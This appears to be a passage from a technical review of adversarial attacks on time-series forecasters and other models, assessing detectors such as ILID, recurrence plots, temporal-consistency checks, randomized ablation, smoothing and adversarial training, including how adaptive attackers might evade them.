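Ma and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker can't know which subsample length, sampling rule or set of subsamples the defender uses. Four subsamples give six similarity scores, and the defender may average any of the 63 non-empty subsets of those scores. On the Romanian data with TimeGPT, the team tried averages of one to six scores. The FRR was 0% each time, and the FAR ranged from 0% to 6.1% and was highest when all six scores were averaged.

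These tests show that ILID works under many settings, but they used ordinary DGA inputs, so they don't measure how well an attacker who knows about the settings could do.

The randomness is also limited. Ma and colleagues compare it to a random seed, which the defender chooses once and keeps. An attacker who can tell whether ILID accepted an input may learn what gets through by trying repeatedly. A defender could make this harder by calibrating a threshold for every setting in advance and drawing a new setting for each window.

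Even then, the attacker may not need to guess. If the attacker shifts a run of 12 neighbouring timesteps by the same amount, each subsample contains six altered values at stride 2, four at stride 3 and three at stride 4. Eight such runs alter 96 of 256 timesteps, fewer than in Ma and colleagues' sparse test. It is unknown whether this perturbation would distort TimesFM's forecast enough, because the attacker has much less freedom when 12 timesteps must move together.

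An attacker with gradients could look for the best compromise directly:

maximise ℒ( f(x + δ), y ) + λ · C(x + δ)

Here C is the average similarity of the subsample forecasts over all the strides the defender might use, and λ is the weight the attacker puts on evading ILID. Taking every n-th value doesn't block the gradient, so PGD can optimise this objective on TimesFM, with or without a limit on how many timesteps it changes. Covering strides 2, 3 and 4 together requires nine subsample forecasts and one full forecast per step. Ma and colleagues didn't run an attack of this kind, so their experiments don't fully support their claim of resilience to adaptive attacks.

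### Missed inputs that did no damage

Ma and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the inputs ILID missed were harmless, but others did serious damage. One of the Northern Illinois cases roughly tripled the MAE, from a clean error of 0.406 to 1.245.

Removing the harmless misses would lower the FAR, but one would also have to remove the harmless inputs that ILID caught. Ma and colleagues examined only the misses, so the FAR for harmful inputs alone remains unknown. In comparing the sparse and dense attacks, they also don't say whether the two dense misses and the one sparse miss did any damage. Excluding a single harmless dense miss would leave one miss for each attack.

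### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the sparse test or an attack built specifically against ILID. The closest follow-up is by Shi and colleagues, whose team includes several of ILID's designers. They describe ILID in one sentence and note that it doesn't specify how to repair a flagged input so that forecasting can continue.

Shi and colleagues' own detector also uses the split into odd and even timesteps. A small added network estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the detector smooths the input and scores it again. If the smoothed input is still flagged, the detector splits it in two, pads each half with zeros to the original length and scores the halves separately. Shi and colleagues interpret a benign score for both halves as a sign that the split disrupted an adversarial pattern. Unlike ILID,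 this procedure doesn't compare the two halves' forecasts with each other. Its result is one of several inputs to the final decision.

Shi and colleagues tested their detector on DGA and on GenIAS, a method that generates realistic anomalies. Unfortunately, they didn't test it on a sparse attack or compare it with ILID, and some of their results look worse than ILID's. With TimesFM on Romanian electricity data under DGA, their detector had an F1 of 0.78 to 0.79. ILID made no errors (an F1 of 1) with TimesFM on what appears to be the same dataset. The two papers use different versions of TimesFM and different test windows, and the strength of DGA may also differ, so the gap doesn't prove that ILID is the better detector. Running both on the same windows would show which is better, and adding a sparse attack at several perturbation ratios would require little extra work.

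## Defences designed for localized perturbations

ILID compares forecasts from subsamples that each span the whole window. Other defences search for the altered timesteps, compare one part of the sequence with the rest, filter out suspicious values, or train the model to withstand perturbations. Researchers developed most of these other defences for speech, images and video, and tested few of them on forecasting models.

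### Scoring single timesteps and short stretches

The simplest local detector is the largest-deviation test. In the earlier two-test example, its threshold of 4.11 gave an FRR of 1%, but only because the clean residuals followed a normal distribution. Real series jump more often than a normal distribution predicts, even without an attack. For example, a storm, a public holiday or a factory restart can abruptly change electricity demand.

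Suppose the clean residuals instead follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional large jumps, scaled to a variance of 1. The threshold of 4.11 then flags about 56% of clean 256-timestep windows. Bringing that back to 1% requires a threshold of about 10.5, where the detector flags a window with two shifts of 5 hardly more often than a clean one. The remedy is a better prediction. If the prediction accounts for the holiday, the drop in demand no longer produces a large residual.

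A local detector can also sum the residuals over short stretches, which helps if the attacker shifts neighbouring timesteps in the same direction. If 20 neighbouring timesteps each shift by 1.58, no single one stands out, but their sum, divided by √20 to keep its variance at 1, shifts by 7.07.

The start and end of such a stretch are unknown, so the detector has to test every possible stretch, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. A window of 256 timesteps contains 32,896 stretches. With normally distributed residuals and a total FRR of 1%, a single test needs a threshold of 2.58, a test of every timestep needs 4.11, and a test of every stretch needs at most 5.12. Even with this higher threshold, a scan of every stretch catches at least 97% of these attacks, while the sum of squares catches 41% and the largest single residual 12%. But if the attacker alternates the signs,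 the changes cancel in the sum and the scan hardly responds.

On a live hourly feed, a genuine spike, such as one caused by a storm, stays in the window for 256 hours, so a detector that rescans the window every hour may flag 256 forecasts in a row. The operator can avoid this by investigating a flagged reading once and recording the result.

### Recurrence plots

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, turn the series into an image. In a recurrence plot, the brightness of the cell in row t and column u is

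R(t, u) = |x_t − x_u|

Altering one timestep changes one row and one column, which form a thin cross. With 256 timesteps, the cross covers 510 of the 65,536 cells, or 0.8%. Altering 102 timesteps can change 64% of the cells. The detector works in four steps:

1. Make two extra copies of the plot with opening and closing, standard image operations that suppress or amplify small details.
2. In each of the three images, subtract from every cell the average of its 7 × 7 neighbourhood and divide by the local contrast.
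3. Fit a bell-shaped curve with two parameters to all the cells of each image, which gives six numbers.
4. Compare these numbers with those of clean series, using a support vector machine trained only on clean data.

The perturbation appears as a local artefact, but each curve summarises an entire image, so the detector examines the whole sequence. After step 2, a single altered timestep affects about 5% of the cells, and the other 95% dilute its effect on the six numbers.

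Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested the method on 85 datasets against FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, a version of BIM with momentum. It ranked above an earlier detector based on complexity measures, which failed to produce usable features on 13 of the datasets. All four attacks are dense, and the attacker didn't know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar reported rankings rather than error rates, but they set the support vector machine to treat 10% of the clean data as outliers, which suggests an FRR of roughly 10%.

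They also showed, for two datasets, that random noise produces different features from an attack. Genuine spikes would be a harder test, because a spike at one timestep produces the same kind of cross in the plot as a sparse attack. The method was on average 3.65 times as fast as the earlier detector. But the plot's size grows with the square of the series length, and on the longest series (2,709 timesteps) the method was slower.

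### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces a consistency check for speech recognition. The defender transcribes the first part of a recording, such as the first half, and then the whole recording. If the recording is clean, the short transcript should match the beginning of the full one. A perturbation that makes the whole recording transcribe as "this is an adversarial example" may not produce a sensible transcript when only half of the recording is used. In one case, the first half was transcribed as "thes on adequate".

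The check's AUC, the probability that a random adversarial recording looks more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.930 and 0.936 on two speech datasets, with suspicion measured by the share of differing words. The attack could alter the entire recording, so the check does handle dense attacks, but it could still miss many of them. If clean and adversarial scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a check with an AUC of 0.93 would catch about 41% of attacks when it wrongly rejected 1% of clean recordings, and 67% when it wrongly rejected 5%.

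Yang and colleagues also attacked the check knowing where it divides the recording. One attack altered only the first part, to try to make the short and full transcripts agree. It succeeded on one recording in each set of 50 (2%). The rate was low mostly because altering only the first part usually could not force the chosen sentence, rather than because the detector caught the attack. An untargeted attack on a forecaster has an easier task because it does not have to force a particular output. Another attack perturbed the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer gave the intended transcript.

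A third attack optimised the full transcript and the short one together. The table shows the AUC on the measure of differing words:

| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the defender used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.957 |
| 1/2 | Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.665 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | Random, 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.785 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the check resists adaptive attacks. It does so fairly well if the defender draws a new cut each time, but it is only slightly better than guessing if the cut is fixed and the attacker knows it. Attacks prepared for three cuts also weakened the check when the cut was random. ILID has the same problem with its strides, as the earlier discussion of a combined objective showed.

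The check may also miss sparse attacks that change words near the end, because it compares only the beginnings of the two transcripts, which such attacks may leave intact. Comparing the endings as well would cover this gap but would require another transcription.

### Comparing neighbouring video frames

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to build an artificial version of each video frame from its neighbours, runs the model on both versions, and flags the frame if the outputs disagree. It reports a detection rate above 95%, in about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. If that is the time per frame, only the fast end of the range keeps up with ordinary video at 25 frames per second.

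Their adaptive attacker had access to the detector and optimised the perturbation to work on average over the detector's random choices, but the detection rate stayed almost the same. This is stronger evidence than there is for most of the defences here, although it comes from video models from 2019.

In *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, Jia, Wei and Cao (2019) label every frame separately and count the frames whose label differs from those of both neighbours. They treat the video as clean if these frames make up less than 17.5% of the total, as sparsely attacked if they make up 17.5% to 30%, and as densely attacked if they make up more than 30%.

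This count works poorly for very sparse attacks. In a 40-frame clip with otherwise steady labels, one altered frame gives a share of 2.5%, and the attacker could alter six isolated frames without reaching the threshold. Two neighbouring altered frames with the same wrong label aren't counted, because each agrees with one neighbour.

False alarms are also a problem. At the chosen threshold, the check flagged 88% of the adversarial videos, and 68% of the videos it flagged were adversarial. Jia and colleagues report testing twice as many adversarial videos as clean ones, but with that split, some of their other figures would imply more false alarms than clean videos. If the groups were equal in size, the check flagged about 41% of the clean videos. By the same arithmetic, it labelled about 54% of the sparse attacks as dense.

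In *PAT*, Thakur (2021) trains a frame detector on artificial perturbations, so it needs no examples of the real attack. The detector is meant to handle both sparse and dense attacks, and it had a high detection rate in tests on two video datasets.

### Filtering out the altered values

A defence can also try to remove perturbations without first detecting them. A median filter replaces each value with the median of a short stretch around it. With a width of five, the filter changes the middle value of (10, 11, 20, 12, 11) from 20 to 11. If at most two of the five values are altered, the median stays within the range of the other three.

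If the attacker alters 102 of 256 timesteps at random, about 32% of the stretches contain at least three altered values. With five altered timesteps, almost none do. The attacker can get around the filter by grouping the changes, for example by shifting five consecutive values by the same amount. A constant shift of the whole window also passes through. The filter also damages clean data by flattening genuine one-hour peaks in demand.

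Yang and colleagues found that applying a median filter to audio reduced the success rate of one attack on a classifier of spoken commands from 84% to 2.7%. They then ran an adaptive attack on a speech-to-text system, passing the gradient through the filter to whichever value was the median. This attack succeeded on 98% of recordings in one dataset and 96% in the other, but it needed a perturbation with about four times the amplitude of the ordinary one.

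In video, Jia and colleagues replace altered frames with reconstructions. They divide a frame into patches, find the most similar patch in an earlier clean frame, and rebuild the frame from those patches and a compressed record of the differences. Compression discards much of the perturbation. The table compares this with a denoiser that processes each frame on its own. The figures are classification accuracies:

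| Network and input | No defence | Denoiser | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, clean | 78% | 66% | 76% |
| Recurrent network, sparse attack | 31% | 55% | 64% |
| 3D convolutional network, clean | 89% | 81% | 88% |
| 3D convolutional network, dense attack | 59% | 73% | 59% |

Reconstruction lowers accuracy only slightly on clean videos and works well against the sparse attack, but it doesn't help against the dense one, which leaves no clean frames to copy from. The two attacks targeted different networks, which may explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues also used their detector to choose between the two defences. On an equal mix of clean, sparse and dense videos, this raised accuracy from 26% to 48%, only four points higher than with the denoiser alone. They didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

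### A guarantee from keeping a few timesteps

Randomized ablation discards most of the input in each classification to obtain a proof of robustness. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed it for images. The defender keeps a few pixels at random, hides the rest, and classifies what is left. After repeating this many times, the defender outputs the class predicted most often.

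The same argument works for a time series. Suppose the defender keeps m of T timesteps and the attacker has altered k. There are C(T, m) ways to choose the m timesteps, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of these, C(T − k, m) avoid every altered timestep. The chance of keeping none of them is therefore

q = C(T − k, m) / C(T, m)

Whenever this happens, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received without the attack, so its vote can't change. At most a share Δ = 1 − q of the votes can. If a class has a share p of the votes on some input, it still has at least p − Δ after the attacker alters any k timesteps. It is certain to win if

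p − Δ > 0.5

This is true whatever values the attacker inserts and however much the attacker knows. For T = 256 and m = 16, the requirement grows quickly:

| Altered timesteps (k) | Chance of keeping none (q) | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 56.3% |
| 5 | 0.722 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 0.518 | 98.2% |
| 25 | 0.183 | Impossible |
| 102 | 0.0002 | Impossible |

With five altered timesteps, the guarantee holds if a class wins 78% of the votes. With more than ten, even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing. With 102, or 40% of the window, nearly every sample contains an altered timestep, so the attacker could in principle change almost every vote. Keeping fewer timesteps per sample helps, but to certify predictions against a 40% attack, the defender would have to keep just one, and the classifier would have to choose the right class about 90% of the time from a single reading.

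An attack can fail even where the guarantee no longer holds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels and could certify at least half of the images against changes to eight pixels. The attack they ran had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with nine against an unprotected network.

The price is lower accuracy on clean data:

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, ablated | Median guarantee |
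|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Each prediction also used 10,000 ablated samples, so one protected forecast would cost $99 at the TimeGPT price that Ma and colleagues paid. Because the defender estimates the vote from samples, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong at these settings.

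A forecaster returns numbers instead of votes, but the defender could take the median of the forecasts from all the samples. If an attacker can change a share Δ of these forecasts, the median stays between the (0.5 − Δ) and (0.5 + Δ) quantiles of the clean forecasts. For k = 5, that is between the 22nd and 78th percentiles. This range is useful only if the model can forecast consistently from 16 scattered readings, which is difficult when the series has a daily cycle.

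### Smoothing and adversarial training for forecasters

Liu, Park and colleagues tested three defences against their deterministic and probabilistic attacks on DeepVAR. Data augmentation trains the forecaster on noisy inputs. Randomized smoothing also adds noise at prediction time and averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. Mini-max training alternates between improving a simulated attacker and improving the forecaster against it.

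Smoothing comes with a certificate. If G is the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast, which gives the probability of each range of outcomes, then

largest change in G ≤ (√d / σ) · ‖δ‖₂

where d is the number of series and σ the noise level. The bound depends on the total size of the perturbation and doesn't care how many timesteps it touches, so it covers dense and sparse attacks alike. But it is loose. A probability can't change by more than 1, so with ten series and σ = 0.1 the bound says nothing once ‖δ‖₂ exceeds about 0.03. In the experiments, the attacker could change a single value by half the largest value in the window.

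The table shows the weighted quantile loss:

| Data and attack | No defence | Augmentation | Smoothing | Mini-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, nine series, deterministic | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, nine series, deterministic | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, nine series, probabilistic | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |
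| Electricity, one series, probabilistic | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |

Mini-max training clearly helps when the attacker alters many series, especially on the traffic data. When the attacker alters one electricity series, all three defences perform worse than no defence. Liu, Park and colleagues say that smoothing and augmentation work well when few series are altered, but this result doesn't support that.

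The results also depend on the error measure. Against the deterministic attack on nine electricity series, mini-max training lowered the quantile loss but raised the average percentage error from 101% to 125%. On clean data, the defences often improved the forecasts, but mini-max training raised the loss for Wikipedia page views from 0.165 to 0.233.

The probabilistic attack belongs to the same family as the simulated attacker in mini-max training, so the test favours that defence. Neither attack was designed to account for the averaging step in smoothing. Because both attacks can alter a chosen series at every timestep, the results provide little evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who can alter all the series, but only for a few hours.

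### Why cheap training against sparse attacks fails

Adversarial training means generating an attack at each training step and teaching the model to give the right answer anyway. Strong attacks take many gradient steps, so training with them is slow. To defend against dense attacks, researchers can often train with one-step attacks like FGSM instead. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, examined whether this also works when the attacker may alter only a few pixels.

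Image classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines the strongest available white-box and black-box sparse attacks. A classifier trained with a 20-step attack labelled 36.2% of the attacked images correctly, while one trained with a one-step attack labelled none correctly. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, where a model learns to handle the weak attack it trained on but remains defenceless against stronger ones.

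With dense attacks, the usual cause is that the one-step perturbation has the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also explains the sparse case by scaling the one-step perturbation up and down. The classifier was right on 77.5% of clean images, 69.1% with a fifth of the perturbation, and 90.4% with all of it. No scale brought accuracy close to the 0% seen under the strong attack, and the full perturbation made images easier to classify. The strong attack also altered largely different pixels. They conclude that the one-step attack chooses poor positions, so the model never trains on the changes that would hurt it. Attacks that rank positions by a single gradient have the same weakness.

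Training against more altered pixels improves the positions somewhat but makes training unstable. When training used six times the test budget, accuracy on clean images fell to 32.5%, and the strong attack still reduced accuracy to zero.

Sparse attacks also make the training objective less smooth. A tiny update to the model can move the strongest attack to entirely different positions, which makes the training gradient jump. The size of the jump depends on how far apart the old and new perturbations can be. Two sparse perturbations that each change 360 of an image's 3,072 values by up to 1 can differ by √720, or about 26.8, in ℓ2 norm. Two dense perturbations that change each value by up to 8/255 can differ by at most 3.5.

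Zhong and colleagues smooth the objective by replacing hard labels with soft ones, which spread some probability over the other classes, and using a loss that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They report that this prevents the overfitting and narrows the gap to multi-step training. The balancing loss alone makes a large difference. With it, the unsmoothed baselines reached 31.0% after one-step training and 61.7% after 20-step training.

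Anyone training a forecaster against sparse attacks would face the same choice between attacks that need a lot of compute and attacks that perturb badly chosen points. The training also requires the model's weights, so anyone who rents access to a closed model such as TimeGPT cannot use this defence.

### What a second test costs in false alarms

An operator who can't retrain the model can still run both a local test and a pooled test and flag a window if either one fires. If each has a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. On an hourly feed, which produces 8,760 forecasts a year, adding the second test would cause up to 88 more false alarms a year.

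With two tests, the operator can keep the total false-alarm rate at 1% by setting each test's rate to 0.5%. In the two-test example, this raises the threshold for the largest deviation to 4.27 and the threshold for the sum of squares to 318.

Genuine spikes tend to set off both tests at once, so using both adds fewer false alarms. A residual of 10 adds about 100 to the sum of squares, whose clean average is only 62 below the new threshold. The combined FRR may therefore be well under the sum of the two rates, so it is better to measure it on clean windows than to add the rates. This takes a lot of data, because at a rate of 0.5%, 200 clean windows would produce only one false alarm per test on average.

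An attacker who knows both thresholds can also evade the pair. If every residual stays at or below 4.27, the attacker can add a perturbation energy of about 62 to an average window before the sum reaches 318, which is almost as much energy as the dense attack in the example used.
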